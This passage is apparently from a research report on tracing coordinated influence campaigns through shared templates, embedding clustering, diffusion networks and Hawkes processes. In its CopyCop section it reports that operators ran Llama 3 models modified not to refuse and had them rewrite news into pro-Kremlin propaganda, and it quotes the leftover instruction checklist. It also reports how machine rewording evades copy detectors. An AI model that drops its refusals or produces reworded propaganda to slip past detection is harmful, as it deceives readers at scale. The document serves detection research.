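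The main obstacle is that templates are also common in legitimate text. The 23 Spanish tweets were useful automated earthquake notices for a Mexican coastal town. A web crawl also contains millions of product listings, legal notices and weather reports with fixed wording and changing details. An analyst would have to discard these first, perhaps by keeping only templates that express an opinion, and would still have to separate honest petitions from forged ones.

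### Talking points without shared wording

An analyst can recover a template only if the texts share fixed wording. Suppose a lobby group sends 50 columnists a memo with five claims against data centres, and each columnist writes a separate article. The articles may share no unusual phrases, but an analyst can still compare which claims appear together, in what order, and with what peculiar details.

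Rare material should count for more than common material. A simple weight for a claim is

weight = log₂(N / n)

where N is the number of articles in the collection and n is the number that make the claim. In a million articles, a claim that appears in 100,000 has a weight of 3.3. A factual error that appears in only ten has a weight of 16.6, as much as five of the common claims together. An analyst can add up the weights of everything two articles share and look first at the pairs with the highest totals.

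Adding the weights treats the claims as independent, but people who make one claim are often more likely to make others. If five claims each appeared independently in a tenth of all articles, only about ten articles in a million would contain all five. But people who think that data centres raise electricity bills are also likely to complain about water and noise. If each claim appears in half of 100,000 articles by opponents, about 3,100 of those articles would contain all five by chance, without a shared memo. The proper comparison is therefore with articles that take the same side and have no known connection to the campaign.

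The order of the claims can add a little evidence of a shared template. Five claims can be arranged in 120 orders, so two long articles that use the same one deserve a closer look. But many arguments have a natural sequence, such as problem, cause and remedy, and any two accounts of the same dispute will probably both be chronological.

Shared mistakes are usually better evidence because two people have no good reason to make the same one independently. BuzzFeed News points to a phrase that recurred in Kao's comments, "is a exploitation of the open Internet". The template's author probably wrote "a" with a word such as "betrayal" in mind and forgot that another option began with a vowel. Some of the comments Media Bridge uploaded also had street addresses that exactly matched the stolen records, including one with underscores instead of spaces.

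An odd phrase may have a public source, however. The Quartz reporter thought "light-touch approach" sounded strange and took it for a lazy synonym, then found similar wording in the FCC chairman's draft. The chairman had used "light-touch" since taking office, so anyone who followed the debate could have picked it up. Even a shared error shows only that two texts have a common source, such as a press release from which two reporters copied the same wrong figure.

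### CopyCop and machine rewriting

A language model can word every copy differently at almost no cost. The Russian network CopyCop has used language models this way since at least early 2024. The security company Recorded Future, which named the network, also calls it Storm-1516, while *Propaganda Forensics* treats CopyCop as the websites where the Storm-1516 operation publishes.

Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes how the network's operators took articles from established news outlets and had a language model translate them, reword them and add a political slant. Three days after that report appeared, they had about 120 new websites. According to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), the network was posting altered articles within 24 hours of the originals,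 under the names of more than 1,000 invented journalists.

The rewriting left some traces of the source. Two of the sites published articles with different headlines and text, but both used an image whose file name contained a headline from The Epoch Times, a US newspaper. The file name showed which article the operators had started from. This is the same kind of evidence as a shared misprint, but it is in the web page's code, so someone who has only the page's extracted text would not see it.

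Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 new sites between January and September 2025, some of them in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. The operators had probably also stopped depending on Western AI companies. Recorded Future found evidence that they ran versions of Meta's freely available Llama 3 models, modified not to refuse requests, on their own servers.

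That independence seems to have led to mistakes. One article on a site posing as a local American outlet contained the model's remark that it was working "within my knowledge cutoff of January 2023". Another included output saying that the text the model had received was unclear and asking for more context. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, leading to more such mistakes. In June 2024 the company had reported fewer such traces than before, so their number may depend on the operators' current software and how carefully they check its output.

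The most revealing slip is in one of the 2,646 French articles that *Propaganda Forensics* collected from 84 websites. The article ended with the model's checklist of ten instructions and whether it had followed each. The model was told to rewrite the source in French, avoid mentioning other media, condemn President Macron and the Ukrainian leadership, and present Vladimir Putin favourably. It was also told to dwell on France's economic problems if the source mentioned them. According to the checklist, the source did not, but the model added some economic criticism anyway.

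The checklist is in effect a template for talking points. The instructions stay the same while the source article changes, so the results share a slant and a few required claims but little wording. On average, quoted sentences made up 11% of the propaganda articles and 32% of the articles in a comparison set from the French press, as one would expect if the model had been told to leave out other media. But the propaganda was also machine-written and published on fake sites, while the comparison articles were written by people for real newspapers, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from that instruction.

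Leftover instructions are excellent evidence where they exist, but most articles have none. *Propaganda Forensics* found them on 50 of the 84 sites, but in only about 238 articles, or 9% of the collection. The article count is approximate because another language model did the searching and nobody checked its results against human readers. A developer who deleted every page with visible leftover instructions would still keep about nine in ten of these articles.

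The same study also tested which model had written the text. The test relies on the fact that language models tend to make fewer changes when they rewrite machine-written text than when they rewrite human prose. All three Llama models that Recorded Future had named changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles, but so did two Mistral models, which nobody had suspected. The test therefore supports the view that a language model wrote the articles, but it can't identify which one. It also took an average of 95.5 GPU hours per model to process only about 5,000 articles, which is too much computation for a whole web crawl.

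By August 2026 all 84 websites had shut down. Any of their pages that a crawler had already collected would remain in its archive.

### Tests on machine-reworded campaigns

Real campaigns make poor test material because nobody has a complete list of their texts. Two studies from late 2026 avoided this problem by producing their own rewordings.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) looks at software meant to stop reworded copies of one news report from passing as independent reports. The software missed 9% of 200 machine rewrites, and 26% when the rewriting was adaptive. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten ordinary rewrites goes undetected is 1 − 0.91^10, or 61%. That is a bad result for anyone who needs to remove every copy, but much less of a problem for someone tracking a campaign, who would still find about nine of the ten on average.

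That test started from pairs of news articles. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) set a harder task on the messaging service Telegram. It hid invented campaigns, each with 5 to 20 channels, among up to 195 real channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. A language model wrote the campaigns' posts. Most were ordinary news chatter, but up to four a day pushed a made-up story. The researchers scored each method by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen campaign channel above a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

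A search for identical text found the copy-and-paste campaigns perfectly, but its score fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 once each channel had its own rewording. A search for shared words and word pairs did better on the reworded campaigns, scoring 0.86 to 0.93 in most tests where the story involved an invented organisation, whose name every version had to repeat, and 0.74 to 0.80 for vague rumours with no distinctive name. Rare details therefore help even against machine rewriting, as long as every version of the story has to include them.

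Embeddings did best, scoring 1.00 against every campaign that posted its story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. When a campaign posted a vague rumour once a day, the score was still 0.87 or 0.94, but at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. The others were real channels that happened to resemble each other, often because they relayed the same news agencies.

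Loosening the threshold made this worse. To catch 80% of the channels in the quietest campaign, the software also flagged 17% of the real channels. The rate was about 30% for real channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and zero for Israeli ones, although the data included only eight Israeli channels. All these results depended on knowing which channel had posted each message and on comparing only posts within six hours of each other.

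Antonakaki and Ioannidis then repeated the experiment in a simulated Telegram where a language model wrote the ordinary channels as well. The score for embeddings fell to about 0.6. By their measure, the simulated channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so a campaign no longer stood out. They warn that everyday posts on real platforms may also become more alike as people use language models to write more of them.

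## Clustering passages that tell the same story

Authors who tell the same story in their own words may share no template. In the Telegram tests, embeddings handled rewording better than any search for shared words. To use them on millions of documents, an analyst embeds every passage and runs an algorithm that sorts the embeddings into narrative clusters, groups of passages that it classes as telling the same story. The analyst doesn't need to know beforehand which stories to look for.

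### From articles to clusters

A group at Stanford University has built the best-documented systems of this kind. For the first, *Specious Sites*, Hanley and colleagues collected 1.9 million articles from their 1,334 unreliable websites. They cut each article into passages of up to 100 words, because an article often covers several stories. On average, an article's passages fell into about five clusters. They embedded all 25.3 million passages with MPNet, an open language model they had trained further on text from the same sites.

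They grouped the embeddings with DP-Means, a variant of the k-means algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. The software compares each passage's embedding with the centre of every existing cluster, which is the average of the embeddings in it. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the passage joins that cluster. If not, the software starts a new cluster with that passage. It then recalculates the centres and repeats these steps until the clusters stop changing.

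With a similarity threshold of 0.60, this amounts to looking for a low value of

J = Σ (1 − cos(passage, its centre)) + 0.40 × (number of clusters)

Starting a new cluster for a passage adds 0.40 to the total, while placing it in an existing cluster adds 1 minus its similarity to that cluster's centre. A new cluster therefore adds less to the total only when the similarity is below 0.60.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, so that each passage was an arrow on a sheet of paper. The cosine similarity of two passages would be the cosine of the angle between their arrows. With invented passages and directions, the first pass at a threshold of 0.60 would go like this:

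| Passage | Direction | Similarity to nearest centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Server farms are why families pay more for power" | 0° | none yet | opens cluster A |
| 2. "Server farms are not why families pay more for power" | 30° | 0.87 (A, at 0°) | joins A, whose centre moves to 15° |
| 3. "Council rejects server farm over water use" | 70° | 0.57 (A, at 15°) | opens cluster B |
| 4. "Clever machines will one day turn on their makers" | 140° | 0.34 (B, at 70°) | opens cluster C |

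At a threshold of 0.50, passage 3 would have joined cluster A, and the centre would have moved to about 33°. Passages 1 and 3 would share a cluster even though the similarity between them is only 0.34, because each is close enough to the cluster's average. A modest change in the threshold can determine whether an analyst sees one story about server farms or two.

The Stanford system ran daily, adding each day's passages to the previous day's clusters. At the end, the researchers dropped every cluster in which one site supplied at least half the passages, since these were often author biographies and similar boilerplate. They also dropped clusters with fewer than 25 articles, which left 52,036 clusters.

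The software labels each cluster with its most characteristic words, which it finds using pointwise mutual information. A word that makes up 1% of a cluster's text but 0.01% of the whole collection is 100 times as common there as usual, and scores log₂(100), or 6.6. One cluster's keywords were "balloon, leaflet, korea, korean, north". A second model then writes a summary from the five passages nearest the cluster's centre.

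Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, extended the method to reliable and mixed-quality news sites as well as unreliable ones, over 18 months. The two systems compare as follows:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 1,334 | 4,076 |
| Articles | 1.9 million | 29.0 million |
| Passages | 25.3 million | 428 million |
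| Similarity threshold | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Clusters kept | 52,036 | 146,212 |
| Precision in 30 sampled clusters | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Best F1 on benchmark article pairs | 0.809 | 0.793 |

The second system's lower threshold does not make it looser, because the two systems use different embedding models, and one model may give 0.50 to a pair that another scores at 0.60. For both systems, the researchers chose a threshold near the one that gave the best F1 on a public benchmark of news article pairs, which people had graded for whether they covered the same story. Anyone who changes the embedding model has to set the threshold again.

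### High precision can hide missed matches

To measure precision, the researchers took 30 clusters and checked whether the passages in each belonged to its story. For the first system, they read up to 500 passages per cluster. The worst cluster, about Noah's flood, was 91% correct.

These excellent results show only whether the passages within each cluster belong together. Suppose 1,000 passages tell one story and the software splits them evenly into ten clusters. Every cluster would be 100% correct, but the software would have found only 49,500 of the 499,500 matching pairs, or about 10%. An analyst would see ten small stories and might not notice the large one. The check also leaves out passages in clusters that the filters deleted.

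The benchmark score of about 0.8 is a better guide because F1 accounts for missed pairs. An F1 of 0.809 means recall is at least 0.809 / (2 − 0.809), or 0.68, which is its value if precision is perfect. If precision and recall were about equal, the first system would miss roughly one matching pair in five. However, the benchmark tests pairs of whole articles, so it doesn't directly measure how well DP-Means groups passages into clusters.

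### Why the second system detects stance

Passages 1 and 2 in the example contradict each other but share a cluster. Grouping contradictory passages mattered less in the first system, which followed stories only among unreliable sites. In the second, 62.5% of the clusters contained articles from both reliable and unreliable sites, and the two groups often took opposite sides, so Hanley and colleagues added stance detection.

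Their software picks out the most characteristic nouns in each cluster, such as "vaccine", and a trained classifier labels each passage as for, against or neutral towards them. The researchers used only the 5,000 most common nouns, but this still gave 96.3 million passage-noun pairs, too many to send to a commercial model such as GPT-4. The classifier achieved an F1 of 0.78 on subjects absent from its training data, and 0.85 on a test made from news.

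The classifier labelled 31.9% of articles about Ukraine from unreliable sites as hostile to the country, compared with 12.9% from reliable sites. For vaccines, the figures were 23.8% and 7.1%. Stances alone separated unreliable sites from the others with 85.9% accuracy. Labelling every site "not unreliable" would already be about 75% accurate, because only a quarter of the sites were unreliable.

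In *Tracking and Identifying International Propaganda and Influence Networks Online*, Hanley (2025) also uses the method to study attitudes to AI in online newspapers, and reports that they began to polarise in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Hollywood Reporter was the most negative site, largely because of what AI might do to writers and actors.

However, measuring stance towards a noun can group different narratives together. A screenwriter who expects AI to take her job, a researcher who expects it to escape control and a sceptic who thinks it barely works are all "against AI", even though the last two contradict each other. To separate them, a classifier would have to judge the stance towards a whole claim, such as "AI will escape human control".

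### Matching stories across languages

Hanley is extending the system to 40,000 news websites in many languages. Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, describe the embeddings behind it. They adapted Matryoshka embeddings, an existing technique named after Russian nesting dolls. Each embedding has 768 numbers. The software compares the first 192 to judge whether two articles share a broad theme, the first 384 to judge whether they share a topic, and all 768 to judge whether they cover the same event. It groups articles into themes, then divides each theme into topics and each topic into stories.

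On the benchmark pairs, this method had an F1 of 0.85 for themes, 0.82 for topics and 0.80 for stories. BERTopic, a widely used clustering tool, scored 0.82, 0.74 and 0.61 with the same embeddings, so the improvement over BERTopic was greatest for individual stories. When Hanley and Durumeric ran the method on the BBC's 2023 articles, the largest story was a strike ballot by British nurses, which 139 articles covered. One of the largest themes combined the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

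The model covers 54 languages, but the original benchmark had articles in only ten. For the others, Hanley and Durumeric had GPT-4o translate articles for both training and testing, so the model may do worse on text written by native speakers than it did in these tests. They also measured how closely the relations between texts in each language matched those in English. The score was 0.84 for Portuguese and 0.45 for Burmese.

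A more basic limitation comes from the training labels. The people who graded the article pairs were told to ignore style, framing and tone. The training data also included GPT-4o's rewrites of each article in new styles, labeled as the same story. The embeddings therefore leave out much of what separates one narrative from another. Stance detection could restore some of it, but in early 2025 Hanley had a stance classifier only for English.

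*Quantifying Narrative Similarity Across Languages* (Waight, Messing and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which two articles share a narrative only if they make the same claims about the same events. The researchers tested this on 3,491 articles in English, Russian and Ukrainian from early 2022, all mentioning Ukraine and biological weapons or laboratories. Russia was then falsely claiming that Ukraine ran an American-funded bioweapons programme.

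The researchers had GPT-4o summarise each article in 7 to 10 English sentences, then list the people, places, objects and events in the summary and, separately, its claims. The 3,491 articles make 6.09 million pairs. Comparing every pair with GPT-4o would have cost about $23,148, so the researchers first discarded unlikely pairs using cheaper similarity models. This left 64,677 pairs and cut the cost to about $250. For each remaining pair, GPT-4o judged whether the two articles had mostly the same subjects and, if so, mostly the same claims.

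Recall is hard to measure here because matches are rare. The researchers estimate that a person would have to read about 1,450 random pairs to find one. They instead took articles from Russian state media, ranked other articles by similarity to each one, and had people read down each list until five articles in a row were about something else. The first round yielded 121 matches, which the researchers used to adjust their settings. The cheap models had kept 116 of these. A second round yielded 47 more matches for the final test:

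| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared five-grams | 53% | 6% | 0.11 |
| Topic model | 10% | 28% | 0.15 |
| Matching "who does what to whom" | 10% | 34% | 0.16 |
| Cheap similarity model alone | 30% | 45% | 0.36 |
| Full method with GPT-4o | 37% | 66% | 0.47 |
| Full method, GPT-4o trained on labelled pairs | 79% | 49% | 0.60 |

The search for shared five-grams found only 3 of the 47 matches. The similarity model did much better, but its F1 of 0.36 is less than half the score the Stanford embeddings achieved on their benchmark. The main reason is probably that nearly all these articles concerned one subject, so many passages were similar without telling the same story. A collection of text about AI would have the same problem. The recall figures are rough because there were only 47 matches, and they come from pairs that other similarity measures had ranked highly.

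Whether a match counts as an error can depend on how "the same story" is defined. GPT-4o matched two articles, one before a NATO summit and one after it, in which Joe Biden said much the same about a possible response to Russian weapons. Waight and colleagues counted this as a mistake because the events differed. Someone tracking a claim about AI from one conference speech to the next would want that kind of match.

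### Asking language models for the narrative

Three methods from 2026 use language models to look for narratives more directly. The simplest uses the model first, as a filter. Schneider and colleagues collected 1.26 million posts from X, Reddit and Telegram, mostly about German politics around the February 2025 election. They had a model with 122 billion parameters read each post and keep those that resembled known campaigns such as Doppelgänger. They instructed it to reject ordinary criticism of the government.

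The researchers then embedded the remaining posts with a model instructed to represent their manipulative intent. They clustered the embeddings with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed points and treats scattered ones as noise. This produced 41 clusters, and a larger language model wrote a one-sentence narrative for each. The narrative for the largest cluster, which had 15,379 posts, was that the government knowingly lets in violent migrants and covers up their crimes.

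A human rater checked 100 posts that the filter had kept and 100 that it had rejected, after setting aside borderline cases. The filter's precision was 0.66, its recall 0.92 and its F1 0.77. These figures imply that the rater agreed with the filter on 66 of the kept posts and found narratives in six of the rejected ones.

The recall is probably too high, because the filter rejected far more posts than it kept. Schneider and colleagues mention keeping about 10% of the data when they explain their computing needs. At that rate, the correctly kept posts would make up 6.6% of the collection and the missed ones 5.4%, so the true recall would be about 55%. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only six missed posts, but it shows why a tester should sample rejected text in proportion to its volume.

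Clustering may not remove all of the filter's false alarms. The filter flagged a post by someone who would vote for a party only if it promised "remigration", a slogan for the mass removal of immigrants. The rater judged this to be a private opinion. Schneider and colleagues expect the clustering step to discard such posts as noise, but if thousands of voters sincerely hold an opinion, their posts will form a dense cluster too. The method finds storylines that resemble known propaganda but cannot show whether anyone coordinated them.

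Das and colleagues build clusters from events and characters. Their software extracts events as a verb and its object, such as "introduce law" and "withhold permit", and keeps pairs in which one event seems to cause the other. A language model turns each pair into a sentence and adds the hero, threat and victim labels. The clustering then looks for a low value of

R = ½ Σ (distance from passage to centre)² + w × (conflicting pairs placed together)

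The second term penalizes conflicting roles or stances, and the weight w sets the size of the penalty. If w is zero, the method is ordinary k-means.

The researchers tested the method on 2,000 articles about immigration and 2,000 about gun control. A measure of how often passages in a cluster had identical roles rose from 27% to 33% for immigration and from 29% to 37% for gun control. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, since the method penalises clusters with conflicting roles. In a more independent test, people read two passages from one cluster and one from another, and tried to pick the odd one out. Their success rate rose from 75% to 85% for gun control but fell from 86% to 83% for immigration.

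The roles seem well suited to narratives about AI, which often cast machines as threats or their makers as heroes. But the software starts from pairs of events, so it would not cluster a general claim such as "Machines will never be trustworthy", which contains no such pair. Its model for detecting causes also had an F1 of only 0.58.

Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *From Repetition to Recognition*, look at narratives that clustering leaves out. They had a language model extract claims from each text. They then grouped the claims in two ways, using HDBSCAN and using an algorithm that finds communities in a network linking claims to the people and things they mention. A language model labelled each group with a statement that a reader could agree or disagree with.

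One test collection had 1,892 news articles in five languages, mostly about the war in Ukraine and climate change. With HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size at 25, a default from earlier work, 83% of the labels were about Ukraine and only 2% were about climate. When the researchers reduced the minimum to 15 and loosened a related setting, climate's share rose to 34%. The automatic scores did not reveal the problem, and people noticed it only when they read the labels. The network method kept both topics at every setting the researchers tried.

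Between 30% and 62% of the network method's labels came from a single claim. Two of the researchers judged labels from both methods without knowing how often each claim occurred. In each run, they accepted between 47% and 62% of the labels as recognisable disinformation narratives, including many that rested on one claim. Upravitelev and colleagues suggest that the judges recognised these from news they had read elsewhere. Single-claim labels matter for training text because deduplication may have left only one copy of a campaign's article, and a clustering method that requires 25 examples would discard it.

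### Narratives tied to no event

Clustering works well on news partly because passages about the same event share names and places. Hanley and Durumeric strengthened this effect by replacing the names in thousands of articles and training their model to treat the altered versions as less similar to the originals. Most narratives about AI, such as "AI will take everyone's job", have no specific names or places to link their passages.

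Results from the second Stanford system suggest what happens to such material. One of the most-covered stories on reliable sites is a cluster whose machine-written summary calls AI "a complex topic" and defines it as the simulation of human intelligence. The summary describes no event and makes no claim that many people would dispute, and the cluster probably gathers background paragraphs from articles with very different arguments. Another top summary describes a football match in which both teams created chances but struggled to score, which would fit thousands of matches. The passages in such clusters do resemble each other, so a precision check may not reveal the problem.

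Clustering can still partly work when posts are not about particular events. Setser, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Content Modeling in Multi-Platform Multilingual Social Media Data*, collected Chinese posts about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's international infrastructure programme. A broad search produced 55 clusters, most of them not tied to a particular event. Experts on China found the cluster labels, such as "China's global leadership", accurate. But the researchers had looked for settings that would give between 50 and 100 clusters and include at least 70% of the posts, so the number of clusters partly reflects those criteria. A label like "China's global leadership" also identifies a subject but not the claim made about it. The claim was easy to guess here because nearly all the posts favoured the government, in keeping with Chinese censorship, but it would be much harder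 to guess for a cluster labelled "AI and jobs".

Embeddings can also blur claims that people would easily tell apart. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026) finds that embeddings can hide the differences between policy narratives when their statements have a similar structure. Clustering could easily group "Governments must slow AI down to keep the public safe" with "Governments must speed AI up to keep the public safe".

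Passages that mix stories are also hard to cluster. Embeddings of unrelated stories tend to be almost at right angles, and the average similarity between clusters in the first Stanford system was only 0.016. If a passage's embedding is an even blend of two unrelated stories, its similarity to each is about 1/√2, or 0.71. That passes the 0.60 threshold for both, but DP-Means puts the passage in only one cluster, so it is missing from the other story's cluster. An even blend of three has a similarity of about 1/√3, or 0.58, to each, which is below the threshold, so DP-Means starts a new cluster for it. Essays about AI often cover jobs, bias and extinction in a single paragraph, so such passages could be common. Splitting the text into shorter passages would leave fewer mixtures, but it would also give the embedding model less context and more passages to process.

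### The cost of clustering a training corpus

The second Stanford system took the equivalent of 12 days on one Nvidia A100, a processor (GPU) widely used for AI, to cluster its 428 million passages. A corpus the size of FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens. English text averages roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so a 100-word passage has about 130 tokens and the corpus has about 115 billion passages. If the time grew in proportion, clustering them would take

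12 × (115 billion / 428 million) ≈ 3,200 GPU-days

This estimate is a minimum, because DP-Means compares each passage with the cluster centres and a more varied corpus would have more centres. Embedding the 115 billion passages would take another 1,900 GPU-days at the speed of the first system, which embedded 25.3 million in 10 hours on a less powerful GPU. Storing the embeddings, at 768 numbers per passage and two bytes per number, would need about 177 terabytes.

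An AI company that set aside 1,000 GPUs could do 3,200 GPU-days of clustering in just over three days. A university group with eight GPUs would need about 13 months.

Filtering the text first would reduce the compute needed for clustering. Tice and colleagues used a list of blocked terms to find documents about AI, and it flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. The same share of this corpus would be about 10.7 billion passages, which would take about 300 GPU-days to cluster. The filter would miss stories that never mention AI, and it would keep many passages that mention it only in passing.

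Language models are too expensive to use on all 10.7 billion remaining passages. The comparisons by Waight and colleagues cost about 0.4 cents per pair. At that price, asking one question about each passage would cost around $40 million, while asking one about each of 146,212 clusters would cost less than $600.

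## Tracing how a narrative moves between outlets and platforms

If each passage in a narrative cluster has a date and the name of the site or account that published it, an analyst can put the passages in order and try to work out who started the story and who passed it on. (Web crawls often lack reliable dates, which a later section discusses.) The order within one story is seldom enough to determine either, so most methods combine evidence from many stories.

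### Starting and amplifying a story

The simplest approach is to see which site published first. In the first Stanford system, which followed only unreliable news sites, Hanley and colleagues counted a site as originating a story if it published an article about it on the day the story first appeared in their data, so several sites could originate the same story. A site counted as amplifying a story if it joined later, but before coverage peaked and within the first 15% of all articles about the story.

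For each site that originated at least 25 stories, the researchers measured how much other sites wrote about those stories in the following week and how soon coverage peaked. They compared the results with those for stories the site covered but did not originate. A site's popularity correlated only weakly with its success at starting stories (0.23) or amplifying them (0.30). Infostormer, an antisemitic site ranked outside the million most popular, did especially well. The stories it originated peaked 155 days earlier than the others it covered. Bare Naked Islam, a small anti-Islam site, was among the best amplifiers.

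These are correlations, and ordinary breaking news could produce them. When a politician resigns, 100 sites may publish on the same day, so all 100 count as originators and coverage peaks immediately. A site that mostly comments on the day's headlines will appear to start stories that spread quickly.

The examples have the same weakness. Infostormer wrote about Jim Cramer, a CNBC host who had promoted shares in Meta, and more popular sites covered the story later. But Cramer appears on national television, so those sites could have found the story without Infostormer. Bare Naked Islam ran a story about Muslim men harassing Ukrainian refugees in Sweden, and Breitbart published a related article 67 days later. That article was about advice a Swedish asylum home had given to Ukrainian women, so it seems to cover a new event rather than repeat the earlier story.

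### Inferring a network from many stories

If one outlet publishes a story a day after another, that could easily be chance, but chance is a poor explanation when the same thing happens with 200 unrelated stories. *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause, 2010) introduces an algorithm based on this idea, called NETINF. It uses only which sites covered each story and when, not the text, to infer a network of one-way links such as "B tends to take stories from A".

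The algorithm assumes that the network stays the same throughout, and that each site gets a given story from exactly one other site. It also assumes that a source is more likely the shorter the gap between the two publications. In one version, the probability that site u passed a story to site v falls with the gap Δ as

P(u → v) ∝ e^(−Δ/α)

where α sets how quickly it falls. A small extra probability, ε, allows for a site that picked the story up from outside the network.

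The difficulty is that many routes fit the same dates. If four sites publish on successive days, the second must have followed the first, but the third has two possible sources and the fourth has three, which makes six routes. For ten sites there are 362,880. NETINF considers only the likeliest route for each story and looks for the network

Ĝ = argmax Σ log P(story | its likeliest route through G)

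with the sum taken over all stories and the number of links capped. It begins with no links and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the total most. This is not certain to find the best network, but Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues prove that it reaches at least 63% of the best possible improvement. In one of their tests it reached at least 97%.

Suppose newsletter A covers 100 stories about data centres on Mondays, blog B covers them on Tuesdays and newspaper C on Wednesdays. With α at one day, the formula gives B a weight of e^(−1), or 0.37, as C's source and A a weight of e^(−2), or 0.14. NETINF adds links from A to B and from B to C. A link from A to C would not improve the fit, because B is already a likelier source for every story C covered. Now suppose A and C also share 20 stories that B didn't cover. A direct link would explain those 20, so adding it would improve the fit.

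Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues tested NETINF on simulated networks of 1,024 sites. When nearly every link had carried at least one story, it recovered 92% to 98% of the links, and the same share of its proposed links were correct. When only half the links had carried a story, both figures were 31% to 39%, since an unused link leaves no trace. The simulated stories spread by the rules the algorithm assumes, so the test shows only how well it works when its assumptions hold.

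Researchers rarely know the true connections in a real network, so the 2011 paper *Uncovering the Temporal Dynamics of Diffusion Networks* used hyperlinks between 500 large news sites and blogs as a substitute. The paper found that its newer method performed about as well as NETINF. Hyperlinks are an imperfect substitute because a site can copy a story without linking to it.

### What NETINF found among news sites

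Hanley and colleagues ran NETINF on the 146,212 stories from the second Stanford system, which added reliable and mixed sites. They stopped adding links at 37,670, when the improvement levelled off. In the resulting network, reliable sites took 60% of their copied stories from other reliable sites and 10% from unreliable ones. Unreliable sites took 32% of theirs from reliable sites.

The researchers then looked only at the 6,762 stories for which unreliable sites had published more articles than either other group. In this subset, reliable sites took 44% of their copied stories from unreliable ones. Some of that increase is due to the selection, because there are few other sources to copy when most of the sites covering a story are unreliable.

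The average delay between a supposed source and its copy was 38.4 days, which is very long for news. Some clusters last for months, such as the one about the US Republican primary, which contains 62,911 articles from reliable sites alone. A site that joins such a cluster in its sixth week is probably reacting to a new debate or poll, but NETINF still has to assign it a source.

NETINF produces a network but doesn't score each site's influence (*A Novel Approach to Participant-Level Influence Calculation in Viral Cascades*, 2023). Hanley and colleagues therefore calculated hub scores, which are high for sites that supply many others, especially those that draw on several strong suppliers. To find the main spreaders of anti-Ukraine stories, they kept only articles that their stance classifier labelled hostile to Ukraine and ran the algorithm again. The top suppliers were RT, Sputnik and News-Front,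 all well-known Russian propaganda outlets. For anti-vaccine stories, the top supplier was Natural News, followed by The Epoch Times.

Specialists would have guessed most of these names, so the result supports the method but reveals little new. The results for the sites that received the narratives are more doubtful. The reliable site that took the most from the anti-vaccine network was Science-Based Medicine, whose overall score was slightly favourable to vaccines. It often quotes anti-vaccine claims, and the classifier may have counted those quotations as the site's own view.

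Hanley and colleagues got their most useful result by searching for groups of sites. They inferred a network from 40,325 stories covered mainly by unreliable and mixed sites, then used a standard algorithm to divide it into communities. One community consisted of 338 supposed local news sites with names such as South Indy News and North Alaska News. According to registration records, all of them used the same registrar, and the researchers established that a single company, Metric Media, owned and ran them. The sites published much of the same computer-generated text. They rarely mentioned either party, but the stance data placed 88% of them on the political right.

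The largest community in the same network had 885 sites, mostly mainstream and tabloid outlets, whose top stories were about the Kardashians. NETINF grouped these sites, like Metric Media's, because they covered the same things at about the same time. Ownership records distinguished the two groups. A search for copied text would probably have found the 338 sites as well.

### Estimating influence with Hawkes processes

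NETINF gives each article a single source. A Hawkes process, a statistical model that seismologists also use for aftershocks, divides the credit among several. It treats every post as something that may briefly raise the rate of later posts, on the same channel or on others. The input is a series of times or daily counts for each channel, and the rate on channel k at time t is

λₖ(t) = μₖ + Σⱼ wⱼₖ Σₛ g(t − s)

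Here μₖ is the background rate, at which channel k would post about the topic unprompted. Each s is the time of an earlier post on channel j. The weight wⱼₖ is the average number of extra posts on k that each post on j leads to, and g spreads that number over the following hours or days.

Suppose a website publishes 0.5 articles a day about a topic unprompted. Each Telegram post on the topic leads to 0.4 extra articles, and the effect fades as e^(−t), with t in days. Just after a Telegram post, the website's rate is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 articles a day. A day later it is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. If an article appears at that moment, the model gives a probability of 0.15/0.65, or 23%, that the Telegram post led to it. The sum of these probabilities over all the articles is an estimate of how much of the site's content Telegram influenced.

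Hanley and Durumeric (2024), in *Partial Mobilization*, applied the model to 16 Russian news sites and 732 Telegram channels that those sites had linked to. They clustered 215,359 articles and 2.48 million messages from January to September 2022 into 29,875 topics. They fitted 17 processes, one for each site and one for all the Telegram channels together, so the model can estimate the channels' combined influence but not that of a particular channel.

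They also recorded the plain order of publication. About 14% of the websites' topics had appeared on Telegram at least a day earlier, while 33% of Telegram's topics had appeared first on the websites. The two measures can be compared for individual sites:

| Website | Content on topics that appeared first on Telegram | Content that Telegram may have influenced |
|---|---|---|
| ukraina.ru | 27.9% | 26.7% |
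| news-front.info | 21.2% | 25.2% |
| rbc.ru | 16.1% | 23.0% |
| katehon.com | 15.0% | 18.4% |
| ura.news | 25.6% | 2.3% |

The first column leaves out the sites' own official channels. Figures in the second column can be larger because a Telegram post may prompt another article on a topic that the site started. In the last row, a quarter of ura.news's content was on topics that appeared first on Telegram, so an analyst who looked only at who came first would have ranked it among the sites most dependent on Telegram. The model attributes almost none of that content to Telegram, perhaps because the site would have covered those topics anyway.

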